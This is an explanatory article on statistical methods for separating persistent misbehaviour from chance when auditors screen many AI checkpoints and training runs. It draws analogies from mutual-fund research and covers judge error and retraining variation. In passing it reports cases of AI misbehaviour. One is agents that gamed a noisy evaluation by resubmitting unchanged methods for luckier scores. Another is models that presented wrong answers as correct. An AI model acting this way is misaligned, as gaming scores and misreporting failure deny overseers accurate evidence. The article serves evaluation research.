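# Separating Persistent Misbehavior from Chance When Screening Many AI Models and Training Runs

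## Why do some harmless models look bad when many are screened?

Developers and outside auditors test AI language models for misbehavior, such as deceiving a user, complying with a harmful request or sabotaging a task. They seldom test only one model, because training produces many versions along the way, developers repeat the training with changes, and auditors compare models from several companies. Screening means giving all of these models the same kind of test and picking out those that misbehave too often. Each test has a limited number of questions, and a model may answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next, so every result is partly luck. A harmless model will occasionally give an unusual number of bad answers. An auditor who tests one model will probably not see this happen, but one who tests two hundred will almost certainly see it several times.

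Researchers who study investment funds have faced the same problem since the 1960s. Among thousands of fund managers, some will beat the market for years by luck, and their records look much like those of skilled managers. To tell luck from skill, researchers use stricter tests when they examine many funds at once, simulate what luck alone would produce, and check whether good records continue in later returns. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended, already use some of these methods, but no published study seems to apply all of them to misbehaving models.

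### Checkpoints, runs, recipes and judges

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "snapshots" and reports results from the final ones unless it specifies others.

A training recipe is the data, starting model, algorithm and settings used to train a model. Each use of the recipe is a training run. Two runs of the same recipe usually produce different models because some choices in training are random. A number called the seed determines those choices. In the experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, only the seed changed between runs. It set the starting values of some of the weights and the order of the training data, and the results still varied.

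Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) write in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that "a checkpoint is one sample from a recipe". They surveyed the model cards (the documents that accompany published models) of 300 fine-tuned language models and found that only three reported results from more than one training run. Readers of the other cards cannot tell how typical the reported run is, and it may not be typical. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), the rate at which models disclosed their own failures ranged from 26% to 90% across 20 retrainings under one fixed configuration.

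A judge, usually another AI model but sometimes a person, decides which responses count as misbehavior. The tested model's misbehavior rate is the share of its responses that the judge marks as bad.

Judges also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an AI grader that reported about twice as many cases of murder in a test scenario as it should have, and the size of the error depended on which group of models it was grading. In the same project, an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 points once the researchers measured the models together in one session. The following example assumes a perfect judge, so any errors come from chance.

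### A screen of 200 checkpoints

Suppose an auditor gives each of 200 checkpoints 500 independent prompts (questions or tasks for the model). The auditor knows from a trusted reference model that the baseline, the normal rate of bad responses, is 2%. This screen is invented, but its baseline is not far from real measurements. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated trajectories, in scenarios that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage.

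Of the 200 checkpoints, 190 misbehave at the baseline rate and the other 10 at 5%. The auditor sees only the number of bad responses from each checkpoint, which averages 10 for the baseline checkpoints and 25 for the worse ones.

Take a checkpoint with 16 bad responses. Is that too many? The auditor begins by assuming that the checkpoint does not differ from the baseline, an assumption that statisticians call the null hypothesis. If it is true, each response has a 2% chance of being bad, and the probability of exactly k bad responses is

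C(500, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(500 − k),

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 500 responses are the bad ones. Adding this up for 16, 17, 18 and so on to 500 gives 0.047. That is the p-value: the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. With 13 bad responses the p-value would be 0.21, which is nothing remarkable. With 20 it would be 0.003.

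A p-value of 0.047 means that a harmless checkpoint would have a 4.7% chance of producing a count at least this high. This is different from the chance that the checkpoint is harmless, which also depends on how many harmless checkpoints there were to begin with, and the p-value doesn't reflect that number.

By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Here 16 is the lowest count that qualifies (15 has a p-value of 0.081). So the auditor flags every checkpoint with 16 or more bad responses, a measured rate of at least 3.2%. A flag means the auditor has judged the checkpoint's rate to be above the baseline.

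| True misbehavior rate | Checkpoints | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (baseline) | 190 | 4.70% | 8.93 |
| 5% | 10 | 98.01% | 9.80 |
| All | 200 | | 18.73 |

The auditor can expect about 19 flags, and about nine of them will be false. The test flags fewer than 5% of harmless checkpoints, but harmless checkpoints outnumber the worse ones by 19 to 1, so even that small share makes up nearly half of all flags.

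Nine is the average number of false flags, and the actual number would vary with the prompts. It would be between 4 and 14 in about 94 of 100 such screens. If all 200 checkpoints were at the baseline, the auditor would still expect about nine flags, all false. About six in seven falsely flagged checkpoints give only 16 to 18 bad responses, so a higher threshold would remove many of the false flags but would also miss a few of the worse checkpoints.

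The effect can appear with only a few models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs at the usual 5% level. In 19% of 2,000 simulations, at least one pair looked different. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but these tests overlapped because each model took part in three of them. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs looked different, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

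Alignment research already includes screens of more than a hundred trained models, and AI agents run some of them. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents invented training methods to reduce failures such as deception, trained a small model with each method and scored the result. The best score was the highest of roughly 150, and the paper warns that it is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". Some agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which was one of the main kinds of cheating that the researchers detected and excluded. Anthropic's summary of the work also describes a trial on an early checkpoint of its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which an agent tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours.

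Some false flags come from a flaw in the detector rather than from chance. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of automatic detectors on 312 checkpoints from 24 training runs. By the study's definition, 216 of the checkpoints were safe. One detector, built on a simple linear method, wrongly flagged 53 of these, including all 45 safe checkpoints of one model, Mistral. Chance errors would have been spread across the four models. This pattern suggests the detector was badly calibrated for Mistral, so a larger sample of responses would hardly have helped.

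### The same problem among investment funds

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, asked whether the managers of 115 American mutual funds could predict the prices of securities. Their returns alone could not answer this, because a fund that takes more risk should earn more on average with no skill at all. So Jensen fitted an equation to each fund's yearly returns:

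fund's return − safe return = alpha + beta × (market's return − safe return) + random error.

The safe return is what a one-year government bond paid. Beta measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. The average beta in the sample was 0.84, so in a year when the market earned 10 points more than the bond, a typical fund should have earned 8.4 points more than the bond. Alpha is the fund's average return beyond the return expected from the bond rate and its beta. Later researchers added more market factors to the equation, but alpha still means the part of the return that exposure to common factors does not explain.

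Chance affects an estimated alpha just as it affects a measured misbehavior rate. Jensen therefore divided each alpha by its standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically differs from the true value, to get its t-statistic. Ranking the funds by t-statistic instead of alpha can change their order considerably. The lowest alpha in the sample, about −8% a year, belonged to an aerospace and science fund with 13 years of data, and its t-statistic of −1.61 is within the ordinary range of bad luck. Another fund had an alpha of about −6% a year, but with 20 years of data and a much smaller standard error, its t-statistic was −4.82, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

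Only three of the 115 funds had an alpha significantly above zero at the 5% level. Jensen pointed out that if every fund had a true alpha of zero, "5 or 6" would still look significant "merely because of random chance". Three is fewer than chance alone would be expected to produce, so these results don't show that their managers were skilled. The expected number is 5% of 115, or 5.75, just as it was 4.7% of 190, or 8.93, in the screen of checkpoints.

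Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, show that simply counting significant funds can be very misleading even when some managers are skilled. In their illustration, 75% of funds have a true alpha of zero, 23% have a negative alpha and 2% have a positive one. A test that gives each zero-alpha fund a 5% chance of looking skilled will select 5.6% of all funds. Lucky zero-alpha funds account for 3.75 of those 5.6 percentage points, or about two in every three funds selected. This is a larger share of false positives than in the checkpoint example because only 2% of the funds are skilled, while 5% of the checkpoints misbehave more than the baseline.

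In the simplest case in *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, from the economist John Cochrane's website, each period's return is the fund's fixed skill plus random luck, so the estimated alpha is skill plus average luck. A checkpoint's measured excess over the baseline likewise combines a real difference with chance variation in the prompts and answers sampled. The comparison in this table is an analogy, as neither Jensen nor Barras and colleagues wrote about AI.

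| Investment funds | AI models |
|---|---|
| A fund | A checkpoint |
| One month's return | The response to one prompt |
| The return that market exposure explains | The baseline misbehavior rate |
| Alpha | The misbehavior rate minus the baseline |
| Skill | A persistent trait |

One limit of the analogy favors the auditor, who can retest the same model. The notes explain luck as the variation that would appear "if you ran this fund over and over again", but nobody can rerun a fund. The years 1945 to 1964 happened once, and a researcher who doubts a record has to wait for new returns, by which time the fund may have a different manager. A checkpoint is a file that does not change, so the auditor can give it another 500 prompts the same afternoon, and another 5,000 if the answer is still unclear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes running a model through many more test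 episodes as "relatively cheap compared to re-training models", and for that reason its main results mostly rest on a single trained model. Retesting does not reveal how another run of the same recipe would turn out, because that requires training another model.

The other difference is that most research on funds looks for good managers, while a safety screen looks for bad models. Jensen's sample contained 14 funds with a t-statistic below −2, when chance alone would have produced about four. This was the most striking excess in the data, and an auditor of AI models would have started there. Jensen passed over it quickly, reasoning that a fund can easily do worse than random selection by wasting money on failed forecasts.

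## How much can one model's measured misbehavior rate vary by chance?

A misbehavior rate needs a standard error, just as Jensen's alphas did. Suppose a model gives one response to each of n independent prompts, and a share p of the responses are bad. For this simple case Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the textbook formula

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 500 prompts and a rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points. About 95% of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a checkpoint at the baseline will usually score between 0.8% and 3.2%. The auditor would need 2,000 prompts to halve that range. The formula is only approximate at such low rates. If 10 of 500 responses are bad, an exact calculation shows that the true rate is probably between 1.0% and 3.6%, a range somewhat higher at both ends.

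The formula accounts for chance in the choice of prompts and in the model's answers, as long as the prompts are unrelated. It doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, which can matter more than either.

### Luck in the prompts and luck in the answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance (the square of the standard error, before dividing by n) into two parts:

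total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance comes from the choice of prompts. Some prompts are more likely than others to draw out bad behavior, and a different set of 500 might contain more of these prompts. Prediction variance comes from randomness in the model's answers to a given prompt. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, also recommends breaking variance down by source.

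With one answer per prompt, the formula above gives the total, however it divides. The division matters once the auditor can afford more responses, because extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the prediction variance. Here are three imaginary checkpoints that all misbehave 2% of the time:

| Where the bad responses come from | Standard error, 500 prompts answered once | Standard error, 500 prompts answered 10 times |
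|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 2% chance of a bad answer | 0.63 points | 0.20 points |
| A fifth of prompts have a 10% chance, the rest none | 0.63 points | 0.26 points |
| 2% of prompts always draw a bad answer, the rest never | 0.63 points | 0.63 points |

For the last checkpoint, the extra 4,500 responses do not make the estimate more precise. An auditor who treated all 5,000 as independent would report a standard error of 0.20 points for each checkpoint, less than a third of the correct figure for the last one.

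Wang measured both parts on more than 100,000 pairs of models, using tests of mathematics, coding and similar skills, and found that prediction noise was usually the larger part. On one set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the data was typically less than half of that from the predictions. For two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint and tested on software problems, it was about a sixth of that from the predictions. In that case, averaging 36 answers per problem would let a researcher detect differences about a quarter as large as one answer per problem would. This is encouraging for anyone comparing neighboring checkpoints, but all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the relative sizes of the two parts may be different for misbehavior.

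Wang also warns about training curves, which plot a model's score at successive checkpoints. Developers normally use the same questions at every checkpoint, so the fluctuations in the curve reflect only prediction noise. Even a smooth curve does not show whether a different set of questions would have given similar results.

Some evidence on misbehavior comes from refusals. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.) A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response differed from the majority label of the 20 for 7.5% of requests. With the temperature held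 fixed, this disagreement ranged from 1.3% at temperature zero to 9.7% at temperature one.

The 7.5% figure is the error for a single request. The error in the model's refusal rate is smaller because errors in the two directions partly cancel across 876 requests. The figure matters more to an auditor who wants to know which requests are dangerous. Even the majority label can mislead that auditor, since a request that draws a harmful answer in 3 of 20 tries still counts as refused. Larsen estimates that 69% of the requests that ever drew full compliance would do so within about five tries.

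The instability also differed greatly by topic. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were. Most requests always got the same label and a minority varied, so the middle one of the three imaginary checkpoints is probably the most realistic.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction variance. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, which triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the measured rate. The middle checkpoint in the table never has more than a 10% chance of a bad answer, so if each answer were a single word, an auditor would see no misbehavior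 at temperature zero.

### Related prompts

Auditors often write a few scenarios and then produce several versions of each. Versions of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. If each scenario has m versions, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two versions of the same scenario, the variance grows by the factor

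1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. When ρ is 0 the versions are as good as unrelated prompts, and when it is 1 each scenario counts as a single prompt.

Suppose the auditor's 500 prompts are 50 scenarios in 10 versions each, with ρ at 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the standard error rises by a factor of √2.8, from 0.63 to 1.05 percentage points. The 500 prompts then give about as much precision as 179 unrelated ones. If the auditor still flags every checkpoint with 16 or more bad responses, a harmless checkpoint has about a one in seven chance of being flagged, and the expected number of false flags roughly triples.

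A correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a test of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

Treating the scenario as the unit of analysis corrects for this, for example by computing the spread across scenario averages. When designing the test, it is better to write new scenarios than new versions of existing ones. In the example, doubling the number of versions per scenario would lower the standard error by only 7%, while doubling the number of scenarios would lower it by 29%.

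### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The auditor of the 200 checkpoints knew the baseline rate exactly. Usually an auditor has to measure the baseline on a reference model, and that measurement also varies by chance. If two models both misbehave at a rate of 2% and answer separate sets of 500 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.63, or 0.89 points.

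Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this. A set that happens to contain many difficult prompts will raise both rates, and the subtraction removes the part they share:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. Statisticians call testing both models on the same prompts a paired comparison, and it requires no extra testing.

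How much it helps depends on how random the answers are. In Wang's example, each model solves half of 164 coding problems. The table compares this example with the middle checkpoint from above, which is measured against a reference model that has the same weak prompts. The figures are the smallest differences, in percentage points, that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Wang's coding example | Misbehavior at 2%, 500 prompts |
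|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 11 | 1.7 |
| Paired, one answer each | 8 | 1.7 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 | 0.7 (10 answers each) |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 | 0.5 (10 answers each) |

With one answer per prompt, pairing noticeably helps the coding comparison but barely helps the misbehavior comparison. The two models in the second column share 100 weak prompts, but in a single pass each fails on only about 10 of them, and both fail on the same prompt about once. The shared weakness becomes visible only after several answers per prompt. Pairing is still worth doing for rare misbehavior, but it helps little without repeated sampling.

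In a large screen, it is worth collecting more responses from the reference model than from each checkpoint. If the reference model scores 1.4% by chance instead of 2%, all 200 checkpoints will look worse than they are, and averaging over checkpoints won't reveal the error. Twenty answers to each of the 500 prompts would remove most of the randomness in the reference model's answers. That is 10,000 responses, a tenth of the total from the checkpoints.

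### Mistakes by the judge

A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad responses that it labels bad. Its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it labels acceptable. If a baseline checkpoint gives 10 bad responses in 500, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches nine of them, but also labels about five of the 490 acceptable responses as bad. The auditor counts about 14 bad responses, of which about a third are actually acceptable.

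Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, express the general relation as

measured rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true rate,

where the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Here that gives 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.02 = 0.0278, or about 2.8%.

An extra 0.8 percentage points in the measured rate can cause many false flags. Suppose the 2% baseline came from careful human reading, while this judge labels the checkpoints' responses. A harmless checkpoint's chance of reaching 16 bad labels rises from 4.7% to 32%, and the auditor can expect about 61 false flags instead of nine. Using more prompts would make the problem worse, because the measured rate would settle closer to 2.8% and nearly every harmless checkpoint would eventually test as significantly above the 2% baseline.

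Larsen found that one judge gave mixed labels to identical responses for 9 of 154 prompts. Such inconsistency adds noise, which shrinks as the number of responses grows. Bias, a tendency to be too strict or too lenient, affects every response, so collecting more responses doesn't reduce it.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much uncertainty ordinary standard errors omit. Three AI judges rated the responses of four models on a safety test. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses added another 16.7%. On this test and in a second application, on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Messing also simulated comparisons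 between chatbots using a single judge and a single wording of its instructions. With 100 comparisons, the 95% intervals were reasonably accurate. With 2,000, they contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's results.

The "right value" in that simulation was the average over all the judges and wordings, so Messing's correction deals with disagreement between judges but would not reveal an error that they all make. Using several judges and wordings is fairly cheap. On the safety test, three of each would cut the standard error by about half for nine times the cost, and a far larger design at 120 times the cost would reduce it almost no further.

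#### When the judge's errors cancel

If the same judge labels both models and makes the same kinds of errors on each, the false positive rate drops out when the auditor subtracts one measured rate from the other. What remains is

measured difference = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true difference.

If a checkpoint's true misbehavior rate is 5% and a reference model's is 2%, they differ by 3 points, and the judge would measure a difference of 2.7 points. The measured difference is slightly too small but has the right sign, and two models with equal true rates would still have equal measured rates on average.

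In the screen, this means measuring the baseline with the judge too. The baseline becomes 2.8% and the threshold rises to 21 bad labels, which brings the chance of flagging a harmless checkpoint back down to 4.3%. But the test now catches a checkpoint with a true rate of 5% about 91% of the time, compared with 98% for a perfect judge.

All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. If its false positive rate were 1% for one model and 2% for the other, two models that both misbehave at 2% would appear to differ by about one percentage point. This can happen in practice, since the grader that overcounted murders did so by different amounts for different groups of models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case, in which two AI judges graded two small models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored each judge by sensitivity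 + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with a single set of error rates, one comparison gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

A judge may well grade two neighboring checkpoints by the same standard, since they write similarly. Comparing different companies' models is riskier, and so is comparing a model before and after a training change that alters its style.

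#### Correcting for the judge

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate: (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.02. To learn the error rates, people label a sample of responses by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this correction and gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the test responses and the hand-labeled sample.

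Feng and colleagues build the same idea into a test that certifies a model as safe enough. They start by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above a tolerated level, and certify the model only if its judged failure rate is clearly below what they would expect under that assumption. The threshold allows for uncertainty about the judge, so it is stricter when there are few human labels. The test kept the share of wrongly certified models near the intended 5% in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers.

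For rare misbehavior, however, the correction adds a lot of uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 responses, and the judge described above labels another 500. Using the variances in Feng and colleagues' threshold, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone would have given 1.4, so adding the judge's labels does not improve the estimate. Even an unlimited number of judged responses would reduce the standard error only to 1.2, because the judge's false positive rate is hard to estimate. The judge should make about one mistake among the 98 acceptable responses that people labeled, which is too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%. Feng and colleagues say their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and one of their main illustrations uses a tolerated failure rate of 25%.

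Having a person read every response that the judge labels bad is often simpler. In the example, this takes about 14 readings per checkpoint and removes most of the false positives, but it doesn't catch the one in ten bad responses that the judge misses.

### Null tests and matched controls

With this many possible errors, it helps to test the whole procedure on a case where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which studies whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse, includes such a null test. Before comparing different versions, Kaplan sampled answers twice from the same unmodified model, using the same 220 prompts, and had a judge rate all of them from 1 to 7. The true difference between the samples is zero even if the judge is biased, because its biases apply equally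 to both. The measured difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

The spread of such differences measures the procedure's noise directly, so no formula is needed. Kaplan also had the judge rate some answers twice and found that its inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance, so using more prompts would have helped more than using a more consistent judge.

Kaplan ran a second null test to check the software, using a faster method of generating text that in theory leaves the distribution of the model's answers unchanged. Any real difference would therefore point to a fault in the code. During development, this test exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality. Null tests sometimes fail by chance. In Kaplan's later study of drift, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the 95% intervals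 excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%.

An auditor could adapt this to a screen by adding 20 copies of the reference model under other names. The screen should flag about one of them. If the baseline came from human readers and the checkpoint labels from the imperfect judge, the screen would flag about six, and the auditor would know something was wrong before accusing any checkpoint. Copies in every testing session would also help catch gaps like the 8.3-point one that vanished when researchers measured the models together. But a null test cannot show that the judge misses some kind of misbehavior in every model, or that it scores one model's style more harshly than another's.

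Even a perfectly measured difference is informative only if the comparison is the right one. Jensen compared funds with the market. The equivalent for a trained model is a matched control, a second model that goes through the same training except for the part suspected of causing the misbehavior.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use such controls in EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, which is the tendency of some models to misbehave widely after fine-tuning (further training) on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to have this effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and seed. The controls showed almost no misbehavior, so neither fine-tuning on those prompts nor the test questions themselves were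 enough to cause it.

The researchers also compared each fine-tuned model with its original version on the same questions, excluding questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. They reported the increase in misbehavior as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over the datasets, scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

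Domingues and colleagues also checked whether a loss of ability could explain the apparent misbehavior. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its apparent misbehavior may be plain error. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but scored only 0.217, which suggests that lost ability does not fully explain the results.

Jensen had to estimate each fund's beta from its past returns, while a developer can train the control and test it directly. But the control's rate also has a standard error, so the control needs as many responses as the model it is compared with. Suppose fine-tuning on bad examples raises a model's rate from 2% to 5%, and a control trained on good answers reaches 3.5%. The bad examples then account for only 1.5 of the 3 extra points. If each model answers 500 prompts once, the standard error of that 1.5-point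 difference is about 1.3 points without pairing.

Domingues and colleagues had thousands of test questions, so their intervals were much narrower, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for Gemma-3-12B. They computed these intervals by resampling the questions. Since they trained each model only once on each dataset, the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

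## Persistent in what: a checkpoint, a training run or a training recipe?

Retesting a flagged checkpoint with 5,000 new prompts can show that it misbehaves more often than the 2% baseline, but not that the checkpoint saved a hundred steps later does too, or that a second run of the same recipe would produce a model that does. A checkpoint may misbehave consistently because of something that happened by chance in its training run. An auditor therefore has to specify whether a claim is about a checkpoint, a run or a recipe before asking whether the result is real or noise.

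### Splitting a measured rate into parts

A simple model of one test result is

measured rate = recipe average + run effect + checkpoint effect + measurement error.

The recipe average is the mean rate over all the runs the recipe could produce. The run effect is how far one run lies above or below that average, and the checkpoint effect is how far one checkpoint lies above or below the rest of its run. Measurement error is the chance variation in the prompts and answers within a single test. If these parts are independent, their variances add.

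The auditor estimates each variance by repeating the step that produces it. In an invented example, a recipe has an average misbehavior rate of 5%, and each test uses 500 fresh prompts. Repeated tests of one checkpoint vary only through measurement error, with a variance of about 0.95 (in squared percentage points). Tests of several late checkpoints from one run have a variance of 1.95, so the checkpoint effect contributes 1. Tests of one checkpoint from each of many runs have a variance of 5.95, which leaves 4 for the run effect, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

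The auditor can use these figures to work out how much precision extra testing would add. The last column is the standard error of the estimated recipe average, in percentage points.

| What the auditor tests | Responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 checkpoint, 500 prompts | 500 | 2.4 |
| 1 run, 1 checkpoint, 5,000 prompts | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 run, 10 checkpoints, 500 prompts each | 5,000 | 2.0 |
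| 10 runs, 1 checkpoint each, 500 prompts each | 5,000 | 0.8 |

Using ten times as many prompts would barely reduce the standard error, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 2.2 points. A larger test set reduces only the measurement error, and the error from variation between runs can be reduced only by adding more runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) prove this for a measure of classifier accuracy, and the same argument works for a misbehavior rate.

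Their analysis also lets an auditor who wants only the recipe average skip the decomposition. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the run scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. This works because the spread of the scores already reflects everything that varies between runs, including measurement error. If all the runs answer the same prompts, though, the result applies only to those prompts.

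Measurements on real models show the same floor. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a single run's score had a standard deviation of 0.0142 with four answers per problem. The paper calculates that 16 answers per problem would reduce this to 0.0085, but that no number of answers would reduce it below 0.0053, because that part comes from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, variation between training runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, so a paper that reports only the sampling error leaves out the larger source of variation.

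*The Free-Recipe Limit* also estimates how much of the variation in a result comes from the recipe and would recur with a new seed. The share was 0.80 for the effect of which datasets the researchers trained on together and 0.20 for the effect of how they arranged the data. The arrangement was about as likely to help as to hurt.

Extra runs are expensive, so it would be convenient to estimate the run effect from the checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. The researchers therefore use the variation between late checkpoints as a substitute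 for the variation between runs, which avoids extra training. However, all 30 of their benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics or coding, and the next experiment suggests that misbehavior can vary far more than ability does.

### Twenty retrainings of one model

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, by researchers at Stanford and Anthropic, is the most thorough study so far of how a safety-relevant behavior varies between runs. Its main task is Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that end by admitting failure. They then trained it for 300 steps with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on solving the problem, so admitting failure earned nothing.

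Researchers repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times from the same starting model and tested each resulting model on the same 20 problems, with 24 answers per problem. The share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3% across runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. The solve rate varied less, from 34.0% to 49.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. When a model did not admit failure, it either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. Wrong answers presented as correct made up between 9% and 28% of all failures, depending on the run.

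Measurement error explains very little of this. Each model failed on roughly 280 of its 480 answers, so sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 points. The researchers estimated the remaining spread in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of an admission divided by the chance of none) at 0.864 for admissions and about 0.166 for solving, though they consider the second figure less certain. With an average admission rate of 63%, a spread of 0.864 puts a typical run between about 42% and 80%. The researchers had picked these 20 problems from a set of 100. On the full set, the models' solve rates varied no more than sampling error would predict, so that test showed no difference in ability among the 20 models.

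The 20 test problems were ones the starting model had failed and admitted failing, which might have exaggerated the spread. On the other 80 problems, admission rates still ranged from 12% to 88%. The choice of detector matters more. The main detector looks for phrases such as "unable to find". Using the broadest definition of an admission instead reduced the standard deviation from 18.5 to 11.3 points, so some runs evidently differed in how they worded an admission rather than in whether they made one.

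Before reinforcement learning, the model admitted 67.7% of its failures. Afterwards, ten of the 20 runs admitted a larger share than that and ten a smaller share, some by a wide margin. The average across the runs was 62.8%. Reporting only the averages would suggest that training slightly reduced honesty about failure, and would leave out nearly all of the variation between runs.

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models, tasks and algorithms:

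| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| Same, from another starting model | 20 | 17–90% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
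| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown, different training algorithm | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

In OLMo, a model from a different developer, admissions varied 7.5 times as much as solving, an even larger imbalance than in the first result. Admissions were also unstable in the two larger Qwen models, but there ability varied a lot too. PPO, the different algorithm, produced a much narrower range. Small trials of three runs each with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread either, so an auditor cannot assume that every recipe produces it.

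### How little it takes to change the outcome

The seed alone does not determine a run's admission rate. In one test, the researchers fixed the seed and the order of the data and changed only how the computer split each batch of 32 answers into smaller pieces. The split would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum. After 300 steps, six ways of splitting the batch had produced admission rates from 18.6% to 84.8% and solve rates from 32.7% to 46.3%.

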